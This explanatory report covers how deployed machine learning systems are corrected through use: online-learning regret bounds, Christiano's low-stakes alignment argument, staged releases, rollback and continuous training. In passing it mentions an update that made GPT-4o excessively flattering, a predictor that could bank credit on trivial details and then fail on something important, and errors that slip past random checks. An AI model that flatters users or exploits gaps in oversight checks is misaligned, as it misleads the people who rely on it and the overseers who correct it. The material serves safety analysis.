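# Error tolerance and iterative correction in machine learning deployment

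## What does it take for a deployed model to learn from its mistakes?

Error tolerance in machine learning is the practice of releasing a system that its makers know to be imperfect and correcting its faults as they appear in use. Developers of spam filters, translation tools and coding assistants commonly work this way. The practice rests on the assumption that each mistake does little harm and that someone can fix its cause before it recurs too often. When a single mistake can do irreparable damage, that assumption is false and the developer needs another way to keep the system safe.

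A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, such as emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". Deployment means using the model on inputs from real users. Feedback is any information about how good the outputs were, from an explicit correction to a user deleting a coding assistant's suggestion. Here, an error is an output worse than one the system could have given, by the measure its users care about. The error rate is the share of outputs, or of steps in long outputs, that are errors.

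Engineers can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by changing the lines that cause it, but a trained model has no such lines. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights as inscrutable and the causes of errors as hard to localise, and adds that short code patches cannot make a model error-free. A lasting fix therefore tends to require more training on data that include the kind of case the model got wrong.

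### Why training leaves gaps

No training set covers everything a system will meet. Even a stop sign can be hard to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it may be tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, and that a car should ignore one on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Each case is rare, but there are a great many of them, and in 2021 models trained on petabytes of driving data still handled them unreliably.

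Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. The confidence matters as much as the mistake, because a medical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence may never trigger a human check. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) therefore want a model under distribution shift to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly.

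Before deployment, developers can partly correct for a change in the mix of inputs, provided that the right answer to any given input stays the same. They weight each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training, so that the training data match the mix in use. If accented speech makes up 0.01% of the training recordings and 10% of the calls that a system receives, each accented recording counts a thousand times, and the estimate depends heavily on a few recordings. If the training set contains no accented speech, the method cannot correct for its absence. Amodei and colleagues also stress that nobody can test the assumption that the right answers stay the same, because developers have plenty of labelled data from training but little or none from deployment.

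The other option is to collect the missing examples during deployment. Paul Christiano argues in *Low-stakes alignment* that developers don't have to anticipate tricky decisions if they keep retraining the model on the ones that actually come up. When the inputs change, the model may behave poorly for a while before it adapts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm its mistakes do in the meantime.

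### Fixed, retrained and continuously updated models

A model with frozen weights does not learn from use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the normal sequence for a large language model, in which developers train it, freeze its weights, evaluate it, and then deploy it. A chatbot that recalls a user's name looks it up in stored text, and its weights do not change. In the piece's hypothetical example, a coding assistant can make the same mistake on the same codebase after the same programmer has corrected it a hundred times.

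Most systems that improve do so by retraining at intervals. The developer collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and swaps it in. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, reports training dozens of candidate models a month for the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. GitHub tests each candidate offline, then has its own staff use it, then runs an experiment comparing it with the current version on real users.

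The interval between a model's mistakes and its next update can be very short. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, updates its coding model by reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor distils these into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, though these figures are the company's own. Even at several releases a day, Cursor tests each version before releasing it.

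A continuously updated model doesn't have that separation, because its weights change while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that frontier models, the most capable ones, were not yet updated this way at scale. Corrections could come almost at once, but the model in use would no longer be the one evaluators tested. The initiative describes a plausible failure in which an assistant that updates on user satisfaction gradually refuses less, because users sometimes push back on refusals, many of them for legitimate reasons. This could happen without an attacker and without anyone deciding on the change. An update can therefore introduce errors as well as remove them, and testing it first helps catch new errors but delays the corrections.

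In online learning theory, a model updates from feedback while in use, and success depends on its performance along the way rather than its final quality. Under suitable assumptions, mathematicians can bound the model's regret, which is the gap between its total result and that of a chosen reference policy.

### Four conditions for correcting errors in use

Whatever the update schedule, correcting a model during deployment works when each error does little harm, a person or an automated system detects it, the correction arrives soon, and the damage can be repaired.

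Any estimate of the harm from an error has to include the worst case. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather data and retrain. If a programmer who sees a bad code suggestion ignores it and keeps typing, the stakes, meaning the most harm one decision can do, are perhaps a few seconds of lost attention.

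A deployed model's mistakes can be hard to notice. Cursor's autocomplete model, which Cursor says handles over 400 million requests a day, gets a signal whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. This signal is plentiful and easy to collect, but it records whether the programmer liked the code at that moment, so a subtle bug that the programmer accepts counts as a success. Spam filters miss some of their mistakes too, because a person who never opens the junk folder never reports the job offer inside it. Christiano's formal argument starts by assuming a perfect measure of how good each decision was, and he grants that no one has this, since some outcomes stay unknown for years.

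The delay before a correction takes effect is its latency, and counting it in decisions is often more informative than counting it in hours. A service that handles 400 million requests a day answers almost 17 million an hour, so a fault that affects one request in a thousand would produce about 17,000 errors for every hour it persisted. That is tolerable for suggestions that users can ignore, but less so for automated trading. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and to each other, and wiped a trillion dollars off share values within minutes.

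Christiano's definition combines ρ (rho), the largest difference in expected value that a single decision can make, with the latency k, which means that the developer can train on everything up to decision t before decision t + k. Their product, ρk, is the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up. If a bad suggestion wastes at most one cent's worth of time and a fix takes ten million decisions, ρk is $100,000, and losing that much would require the implausible case where every suggestion in between is as bad as possible. If one decision can lose $10 billion, ρk is at least $10 billion however fast the developer works, because k is at least one decision.

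ρ already accounts for repair. Christiano measures the value of a decision assuming that the system behaves well at every later step, so ρ includes only the loss that later good behaviour does not make up. A decision may therefore look harmless when it is made and still have a large ρ. Amodei and colleagues contrast a learner in an Atari video game, which at worst loses some points, with a robot helicopter, which can fly into the ground. In this report, a catastrophe is an error whose damage cannot be repaired or made up for later, whether it kills one patient or many millions of people.

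Technology policy researchers reached similar conditions well before modern machine learning. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews the work of David Collingridge, who in 1980 recommended searching continually for errors, choosing technologies that people can still correct, and making performance insensitive to error. He also saw that this is difficult because a technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are unknown, but expensive and slow to change by the time they are clear. A product can therefore meet the four conditions at launch and stop meeting them as people come to depend on it.

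### What an error rate leaves out

Expected cost puts a number on the first condition:

expected cost = decisions × error rate × cost per error

Take two systems that each make a million decisions. The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Spam filter | High-stakes system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cost per error | $1 | $10 billion |
| Expected number of errors | 10,000 | 1 |
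| Expected cost | $10,000 | $10 billion |

The high-stakes system makes errors ten thousand times less often than the spam filter, but its average loss is a million times greater. Comparing only their accuracy would make the spam filter look like the bigger risk. To bring its expected cost down to the filter's $10,000, the high-stakes system would need an error rate of one in a trillion.

The two systems also differ in how much their operators can learn. If the filter's errors are independent of one another, they will almost certainly cost within a few hundred dollars of $10,000 in total, and they give the operator a steady supply of examples to retrain on. If retraining halves the error rate after the first 100,000 decisions, those decisions cost $1,000, the remaining 900,000 cost $4,500, and the total falls from $10,000 to $5,500. The high-stakes operator can't do this, because the most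 likely number of losses in a million decisions is zero or one. The chance of none is about 37%, so a record without losses is weak evidence of safety, and the operator has no error to learn from until one has cost $10 billion.

Expected cost alone is not enough to decide whether to run a system, because it leaves out the system's value. It also treats one loss of $10 billion as equal to ten billion losses of $1, which is reasonable only for someone who can survive the single large loss.

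### Trial and error, or anticipation

The choice between preventing harms and fixing them as they appear is an old one in the politics of risk. Its best-known treatment is *Searching for Safety* (1988) by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. The book's chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* defines anticipation as an effort by a central mind to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared. Wildavsky generally preferred building resilience through trial and error. He argued that the future is too uncertain for people to know what to prevent, and that prevention also gives up benefits, including benefits to safety. He thought resilience was the worse strategy only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and act on that knowledge.

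In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book, Short (1990) accepted that some risks are worth taking early to be safer later. But he objected that Wildavsky counted benefits and harms in the aggregate and paid little attention to who bears them, even though the people harmed by the errors may not be the ones who gain from the trials. Short also argued that deliberate monitoring, often by governments, had uncovered many hazards that experience alone would have missed.

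Wildavsky himself had earlier described a case where trial and error fails. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Weiner wrote that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. They also recognized that a society can exhaust itself preparing for disasters, because the number that might occur is unlimited, even though only a limited number do.

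In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argued that because such risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors", seeing what happens and then responding would not work. After smaller disasters, there are usually people left who can learn from what went wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people within five months, and the saying that aviation regulations are "written in blood". Regulators and airlines could still act on the error that killed the passengers.

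Bostrom demands foresight for dangers that rule out trial and error, but Wildavsky's doubt about foresight applies to these dangers because no one has any trials to learn from. Bostrom's own list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct includes "something unforeseen".

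## Why does a learner that keeps training make a limited number of mistakes?

Online learning theory, a mathematical theory of trial and error, studies a learner that gets inputs one at a time, answers each one, and then receives feedback on how good the answer was. Under certain conditions, mathematicians can prove a limit on the learner's total mistakes before the first input arrives, even if an opponent picks the inputs to make the learner fail.

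### The halving algorithm

Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer, and that the learner has a finite list of candidate rules, or hypotheses, one of which is always right. The learner doesn't know which. The halving algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Take a vote among the remaining hypotheses and give the majority's answer.
2. When the right answer arrives, delete every hypothesis that voted against it.

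When the learner makes a mistake, the majority was wrong, so the learner discards at least half of the remaining hypotheses. If it starts with N hypotheses, at most N/2ᴹ are left after M mistakes. The perfect hypothesis always stays, so N/2ᴹ must be at least 1, which means that M is at most log₂ N. The lecture notes *Online Learning* give this proof. With a million hypotheses, the limit is 19 mistakes, because a 20th would leave less than one hypothesis. The limit doesn't depend on the number of decisions or the order of the inputs.

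Suppose a single word identifies spam, and a spam filter has to learn which of a million candidates it is. No email contains more than a small fraction of the candidates, so the majority at first votes "not spam" every time. The filter therefore makes a mistake on the first spam email, and then deletes every candidate that the email doesn't contain. If the email has 200 different words, at most 200 candidates remain, and the filter can make at most 7 more mistakes.

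Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only one mistake to the limit, but the limit is still very high for large models. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the same formula allows 16 billion mistakes. The halving algorithm shows why mistakes can be so informative, but developers can't train a modern model with it because no computer could take a vote among that many settings.

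### When no hypothesis is perfect

The halving algorithm also breaks if no hypothesis is always right. A single mislabelled email could make the filter delete its best rule for good. The weighted majority algorithm reduces a hypothesis's influence instead of deleting it. Every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and the learner multiplies the weight by some number β, between 0 and 1, each time that hypothesis is wrong. After m errors its weight is βᵐ. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, describe this exponential weighting and then improve on it with a different formula. The learner gives whichever answer has more weight behind it. (If β is 0, this is the halving algorithm again.)

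The proof follows the total weight. With β at one half, each mistake by the learner means that at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, and that part now halves, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After M mistakes the total is at most N × (3/4)ᴹ. The best hypothesis, which made m errors, still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, and the total can't be smaller than that. Solving for M gives

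M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N).

If the best of a million hypotheses makes 100 errors, the learner makes at most 288.

The learner can still make more than twice as many errors as the best hypothesis, however long it runs. It can remove this factor by picking one hypothesis at random, with heavier ones more likely, instead of following the majority, so that an opponent can't tell in advance what it will answer. If the learner also reduces the weights more gently, by an amount that depends on the number of decisions T, it makes on average at most √(T × ln N / 2) more errors than the best hypothesis. For a million hypotheses and a million decisions, that is about 2,600 extra errors, or 0.26% of decisions. For 100 million decisions, it is about 26,000, or 0.026%.

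These extra errors are the learner's regret, measured against the best single hypothesis in hindsight. The regret keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. If the best hypothesis is wrong 30% of the time, a learner with almost no average regret is still wrong about 30% of the time.

The bound also depends on what the learner finds out after each decision. A spam filter that learns an email's true label can work out how every hypothesis would have done, but a chatbot usually finds out only how a user reacted to the answer it gave. *Online guarantees and AI control* puts the regret at roughly the logarithm of the number of hypotheses in the first case, but at roughly the number itself in the second, because the learner may have to try each option to find out whether it is good. With a thousand options, that means about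 ten bad trials in the first case and about a thousand in the second.

### Online gradient descent

Neural networks learn by small adjustments to their weights. In online gradient descent, the learner has a loss after each decision, a number that measures how bad its output was, and calculates the gradient g, the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss fastest. It then moves the weights w a small step of size η (eta) the other way:

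new w = w − ηg

The regret bound for this method needs the loss to be convex, which means that its graph is bowl-shaped, with no separate dips in which the learner could get stuck. Let w* be the best fixed weights in hindsight. For a convex loss, the learner's excess loss over w* on any decision is at most g · (w − w*), the gradient multiplied by the gap between the two sets of weights. The same quantity appears in the formula for how the squared distance to w* changes after a step:

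|new w − w*|² = |w − w*|² − 2η g · (w − w*) + η²|g|²

If the learner does much worse than w* on some decision, the middle term is large, and the step brings the weights closer to w*. This can't go on forever, because the distance can't fall below zero. The argument resembles the one for halving, with distance in place of the number of hypotheses. Let D be the distance to w* at the start and G the length of the largest gradient. Adding up the formula over T decisions gives

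regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The first term comes from starting in the wrong place, and the second comes from overreacting to individual examples. A larger step reduces the first and increases the second. The best choice, η = D/(G√T), makes the two equal and gives a regret of at most DG√T. If DG is 1, the total regret is at most 100 over 10,000 decisions and at most 1,000 over a million, so the bound on average regret per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

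### Batch guarantees and online guarantees

Most machine learning theory assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution. Kakade, in *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*, contrasts this approach, statistical learning, with online learning, which makes no assumptions about how the data arise. Statistical learning leads to a batch guarantee that a predictor trained on enough examples will, on average, do almost as well on a new example from the same distribution as the best predictor in some comparison class. An online guarantee applies to any sequence of inputs and compares the predictor's total result with that of the best fixed predictor in the class.

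*Online guarantees and AI control* prefers the online version because the batch version is almost impossible to apply rigorously to a deployed system, whose inputs normally differ from its training data. An online guarantee doesn't assume that future data will resemble past data, but it requires the learner to keep training, and it is only useful if some single predictor does well on both. If the right answer to the same input flipped every day, every fixed rule would be wrong about half the time, and a learner could be wrong just as often and still satisfy the guarantee.

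Without the assumption about the data, a learner may make more mistakes. An opponent could show it an input, wait for its answer, and then declare the other answer right. The opponent can continue as long as at least one hypothesis agrees with everything declared so far. The Littlestone dimension of a set of hypotheses is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force in this way on the best learner that doesn't choose at random.

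The Littlestone dimension can be far smaller than the halving limit. If a bank knows that exactly one of its million customers is a fraudster, it can assume that each customer is honest until one turns out not to be. That one mistake identifies the fraudster, so the Littlestone dimension is 1, while the halving limit is 19.

The number of mistakes can also be infinite. Suppose the bank must flag every transfer above some limit that it doesn't know. If the limit is a whole number of cents up to $10,000, there are a million possible limits, and an opponent can force 19 mistakes by always choosing an amount in the middle of the range still in doubt. If the limit can be any number, the opponent can keep dividing the range forever, so there is no cap on mistakes. But a bank that sees a random sample of transfers soon learns roughly where the limit is, and only the few transfers close to it remain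 in doubt. Boyd-Graber's *Classification* shows that, in general, the smallest achievable number of mistakes is at most the halving limit and at least the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a set of hypotheses is, and determines whether random samples are enough to learn it. For the bank's limits it is only 1. Some problems are therefore easy to learn from random inputs even though an opponent could force endless mistakes, and most real deployments probably lie between these extremes.

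A guarantee that covers only total performance also allows serious individual mistakes. *Online guarantees and AI control* gives the example of a predictor that only has to match human performance overall, but is far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail. After enough successes on that detail, it could make a completely wrong prediction about something important and still match the human's total. The article calls this behaviour very unnatural and suggests ruling it out by also comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as a human who consults it but relies on ordinary judgement for the important decisions. However, it describes this fix as unsatisfying.

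### Christiano's low-stakes bound

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) applies this theory to AI systems whose behaviour might diverge from what people want. The reference policy is an aligned model, one that does what people want and is otherwise about as capable. The goal is a total loss, compared with that model, of at most

O(ρk√T).

As before, ρ is the largest difference in expected value that one decision can make, and k is the latency, measured in decisions. T is the total number of decisions. O means "up to a constant factor", which is 1 in the examples below.

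Ordinary regret bounds treat the inputs as a given sequence, but a deployed model's outputs change what happens next. Christiano accounts for this by defining Uₜ(y) as the expected total value if the system outputs y at step t and behaves well at every later step. If the aligned model would have chosen y* and the system chooses y, the loss is Uₜ(y*) − Uₜ(y). The value still obtainable after that choice is the starting point for the next step, so the intermediate values cancel when the losses are added up. The sum is exactly the difference between the value of acting well throughout and the value the system achieved. The losses can therefore be treated separately, each no larger than ρ, even though every decision affects the next. If the loss is convex and the aligned model is fixed, the √T bound for gradient descent then applies.

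Suppose that a bad decision costs at most one cent and that corrections take effect after 1,000 decisions, so that ρk is $10.

| Decisions (T) | Loss if every decision is as bad as possible (ρT) | Christiano's bound (ρk√T) | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 cent |
| 100 million | $1 million | $100,000 | 0.1 cents |
| 10 billion | $100 million | $1 million | 0.01 cents |

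The bound is useless at a million decisions because no system could lose more than $10,000 anyway. It becomes informative once T exceeds k², and the average loss per decision keeps falling after that.

With long latencies this takes a very long time. The earlier example of a one-cent error and a fix that takes ten million decisions would need 100 trillion decisions, or about 680 years at 400 million a day. A simple argument for convex losses gives a much tighter bound. If k separate learners take turns, each has its feedback before its next turn. Each makes T/k decisions and loses at most about ρ√(T/k), so together they lose at most about ρ√(kT). For ten billion decisions, this bound is about $3.2 million, or 3% of the most that the system could lose, compared with $10 billion under Christiano's formula. The exact dependence on k in his result matters less than the fact that the loss grows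 in proportion to the stakes but more slowly than the number of decisions, and shrinks when corrections arrive sooner.

This also limits the cost of distribution shift. When a new kind of input appears, the model may get every instance wrong until the first correction arrives, which costs at most ρk. If it needs 20 rounds of retraining to learn the new inputs fully, the cost is at most 20ρk, or $200 with the figures in the table. Fifty such shifts in a year would cost at most $10,000. The theorem is stronger than this calculation because it covers any number of shifts in any order, including large, sudden and unpredicted ones, provided that one fixed model could have handled all of them.

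In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) show how a developer might use the bound in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The company trains the agent through debates between two AI systems, which human judgement decides, until it is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. To stop that fraction from rising when the agent meets new questions, the company keeps training it during deployment with the same kind of debate, evaluating every action and retraining the agent every k steps. Buhl and colleagues consider this continued training step straightforward in low-stakes settings, to which they limit it, but the developer would still need to show that updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model.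 They don't think anyone can yet make a strong version of the whole argument.

### Do neural networks behave as the theory predicts?

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the proof for gradient descent doesn't apply to it. Christiano acknowledges this but gives reasons to expect a similar result anyway. If training fails to find the best weights, that limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory method for building an aligned model also needs an argument that training can find one about as easily as an unaligned one, and he thinks this would provide most of what the regret argument needs. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with the theory, though he said contrary evidence would change his mind.

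The first reason does not compare the model with the people or software now doing the job, which may be better than anything training can find. A company deciding whether to deploy a model will want that comparison. The argument also assumes that the network can learn as well after years of updates as it could at the start.

Recent experiments cast doubt on that assumption. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. They trained small language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its predictions improved. They then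 discarded the copy, so the main model never learned any Vietnamese.

All eight model sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the table that stores the vocabulary), eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle. Larger models improved at first, presumably because knowing more languages helped them learn a new one, and a model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh cycle. The researchers fitted a formula in which a model ten times larger takes about 6.7 times as long to start declining. By this formula, a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens.

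Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the team trained them on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. One of them became slower to learn than at the first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. Inside the networks, the researchers found growing weights, inactive units and attention layers that had become too narrow or too diffuse, but none of these tracked the decline in every model.

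If a network learns more slowly from each new shift, each shift adds more loss than the one before, and the total loss could grow faster than √T. The study is therefore evidence against the view that a network under continual training will behave like the convex case. But it is a preprint on models far smaller than current commercial ones, and the effect was small enough that differences between languages often hid it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured how quickly a model learned one new language and did not estimate regret. They also list remedies that they did not test, such as stronger limits on the size of the weights and periodically resetting units that contribute little. A developer can also go back to an earlier version of the model and retrain it on all the feedback collected since, which takes more computing power but avoids an endless chain of updates.

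A network can also forget old examples as it trains on new ones, so an error the developer has already fixed can return. Corrections in the halving algorithm are permanent because it never restores a hypothesis it has deleted. Continued training seems to work well enough for a developer to rely on it for a limited time while measuring the results, but nobody has shown that it can go on indefinitely with the losses the theory predicts.

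### What counts as one error

Even when a bound of 19 mistakes holds, a learner can produce far more than 19 bad outputs. Christiano points out in *Handling adversarial errors* that a learner can only count an error if feedback shows that the result was worse than it could have been. If reviewers check a random 1% of decisions, a fault produces on average 99 unnoticed bad decisions before a reviewer catches one. Each mistake in the theorem therefore corresponds to about 100 bad decisions, so the halving algorithm's 19 mistakes would mean about 1,900.

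A fault can also cause many more bad decisions than average. The chance that none of its first 300 bad decisions is checked is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Checking 10% of decisions would cut the average from 100 bad decisions to 10, but would take reviewers ten times as long.

The checks have to be random and unpredictable to the system, so that its record on the checked decisions is a fair sample of its record on the rest. If reviewers only looked at outputs that users complained about, the system could do well on every checked decision while making many errors that users never notice.

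Random checks can still miss the part of a problem that matters. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that must determine whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the trainer asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the system if its three answers are consistent. The trainer then picks one half at random and repeats the procedure until it reaches a single number, which a person checks by hand. If the system wrongly classifies 1 as prime but is right about every other number, its answers about the ranges are all consistent, but its answer to the original question is wrong every time. The check reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts on average, so the system will on average give thousands of wrong answers before it is corrected. Christiano concludes that the system needs some way of directing checks to where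 surprises are most likely.

The bound does not apply to a model with frozen weights, because the theorem counts only mistakes that lead to an update.

The bound also limits only the number of errors, not when they occur. A filter with at most 19 mistakes left might make them all in its first week, or might run perfectly for five years and then fail on a new kind of email. In a low-stakes setting the timing makes no difference, because every error does about the same amount of harm. It matters a great deal if an error could have irreparable consequences. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) develops one proposed answer, which is to let the learner consult a mentor before it acts.

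## How are errors found and fixed in systems already in use?

Regret bounds assume that feedback reaches the learner and that an update follows. In a working service, engineers have to arrange both. They typically test a new version, release it to a few users, and monitor the results. If a fault appears, they then find its cause, roll back or repair the change, retrain the model, and add a test to keep the fault from returning.

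### Tests before release

Suppose a company's translation service handles 10 million requests a day, and 0.2% of its translations contain a serious error. The company trains a new version whose translations read more naturally but sometimes swap the day and the month in a date. Before releasing it, engineers run both versions on a fixed set of sentences and compare the results.

These tests don't affect users, and they work well for faults that are common or that someone has thought to test for. The date fault affects only one request in a thousand, and no one had thought to test for it. A test set of 1,000 typical sentences would contain about one example, and one extra failure would look like chance variation.

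A larger test set helps only if it resembles what users do. Cursor mainly trains Composer, its coding model, in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate the computer that runs the model's commands than the person who directs it. Models that imitate users exist, but they introduce their own errors. A coding model can therefore do well in simulation and still frustrate real programmers.

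### Releasing to 1% of users

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens access if no fault appears. The translation company sends 1% of its requests, or 100,000 a day, to the new version. It keeps another random 1% on the old version as a control group.

After a day, the control group has had about 200 failures and the new version about 300. Some difference would arise by chance even if the two versions were equally good. The typical size of that chance difference, the standard error, is roughly the square root of the total number of failures:

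√(200 + 300) ≈ 22

The gap of 100 is about 4.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 such comparisons. The new version caused 100 extra failures that day, and would have caused 10,000 if the company had given it to everyone.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If failures rose from 0.2% to 0.21%, the new version would cause 10 extra failures a day, against a standard error of about 20. The difference, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the number of requests, so it would take 83 days to reach 4.5 standard errors, and the new version would cause about 830 extra failures in that time. Using 10% of requests for each group would cut the wait to about eight days, but the number of extra failures would be the same. The company could also act on weaker evidence, such as two standard errors, but if it tracks 100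 measures, about five will differ by that much even when nothing is wrong.

Staged release is nearly useless against very rare faults, so proving very low failure rates takes other methods. If a fault strikes once in 10 million requests, there is a 99% chance that it would not occur in a day's sample of 100,000. The company would have to run the 1% release for 300 days to have a 95% chance of the fault occurring at least once, and even then someone would have to notice it among 60,000 ordinary failures.

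An overall failure rate also doesn't show which users are affected. The 100 extra failures might be spread evenly across all users, or all fall on speakers of one language that makes up 1% of requests. Those speakers would see their failure rate jump from 0.2% to about 10%. If the new version also prevented 100 failures in other languages, the overall rate wouldn't change. The company can compare the two versions separately for each language, but each comparison then has less data, and more comparisons mean more false alarms.

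Some harms also depend on scale. A trading program that is harmless when one firm in a hundred uses it could destabilise a market when every firm does, and a 1% release wouldn't reveal that.

### Monitoring and diagnosis

The calculation above assumed that the company can count every failure. In practice it sees only signs of failure, such as a user editing the translation or complaining. If one failure in ten leaves such a sign, the first day's figures are 20 and 30 instead of 200 and 300, a difference of only 1.4 standard errors. Reaching the original level of confidence would take ten days, during which the fault would cause 1,000 extra failures instead of 100.

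Error counts miss failures that leave no sign. Someone who reads a wrong date in a translated hotel confirmation may not realise it until they arrive a month late, and may never connect the mistake to the translation. Random checks by professional translators would find some of these errors.

Once the company knows that failures have risen, engineers look at requests where the new version failed and the old one didn't. If many of these requests contain dates, the engineers can test whether the date format is responsible by replacing "3/4/2026" with "3 April 2026" and running the requests again. This test identifies what triggers the fault but may not reveal its cause, which could be in the training data, the reward, or the ordinary software around the model. Rare faults are often hard to diagnose as well as detect, because engineers have fewer failures to compare.

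### Rollback, repair and retraining

Rollback means returning to the previous version. It is often the fastest response because engineers need to know only that the new version is worse, not why. OpenAI used it in April 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. A company can roll back only if it has kept the old version in working order, and it loses whatever the new version did better. Rollback doesn't help if the old version has the same fault, and it doesn't undo harm that has already happened, such as a traveller missing a hotel booking.

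The alternative is to repair the new version. The translation company could quickly add ordinary code that compares the dates in the original and the translation and flags any mismatch. Retraining the model on correctly translated dates would be a more lasting repair. The retrained version could have new faults, so it has to go through testing and staged release again.

Engineers then add a regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't come back. They might collect 500 sentences with dates and block any future version that swaps the day and month in them. The test catches only faults that appear in sentences like those, so a later version might pass it and still get dates wrong in tables. The company also has to keep the test sentences out of the training data, or the model could learn those sentences without learning how to translate dates.

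### Learning from users within minutes or hours

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that keeps training after deployment because a user's interests can change from one minute to the next. Software records what the system showed each user and what the user did, pairs the two into a training example, and trains the model on it, in a loop that takes minutes. A user may buy a product days after seeing it, so the software stores the details of what it showed until the matching action arrives.

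The models are usually several terabytes, too large to copy every minute. But most of that is embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual users and items, and only a few of these change in any one minute. Monolith copies the changed embeddings about once a minute to the machines that serve users. It copies the shared network weights, which change more slowly, once a day.

To find out whether speed matters, Liu and colleagues trained a model on five days of advert click data. They then simulated live use on the next two days by testing the model on each new batch before training on it. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advert above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

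| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

More frequent updates always helped, but shortening the interval from five hours to one hour gained 0.12 points, while shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes gained only 0.02. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The much larger gain may reflect differences in the models and data. The live test also compared continuous training with batch training, so it does not show how much one-minute updates add over hourly ones. Both experiments measured how well the model predicted behaviour, not how satisfied users were.

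Liu and colleagues found that the system could tolerate losing some of what it had learned. They had expected to need frequent backups, but saving the training model once a day led to almost no loss of quality. Their example is a model spread over 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on any day. One machine fails about every ten days and loses a day of updates. With 15 million daily users, that affects 15,000 people, whose recommendations are slightly out of date. A bank could not accept losing a day of transactions from 15,000 customers every ten days. The example covers only one machine in a thousand, so it doesn't show that rolling back the whole model by a day would be harmless.

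When a model is updated every minute, there is no time for the translation company's day-long comparison or for a person to review each version. The developer has to rely on automatic checks and on confidence in the overall training process.

Cursor's loop is slower, and the company has described more of what went wrong in it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains its code-completion model, Tab, on users' reactions. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

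0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

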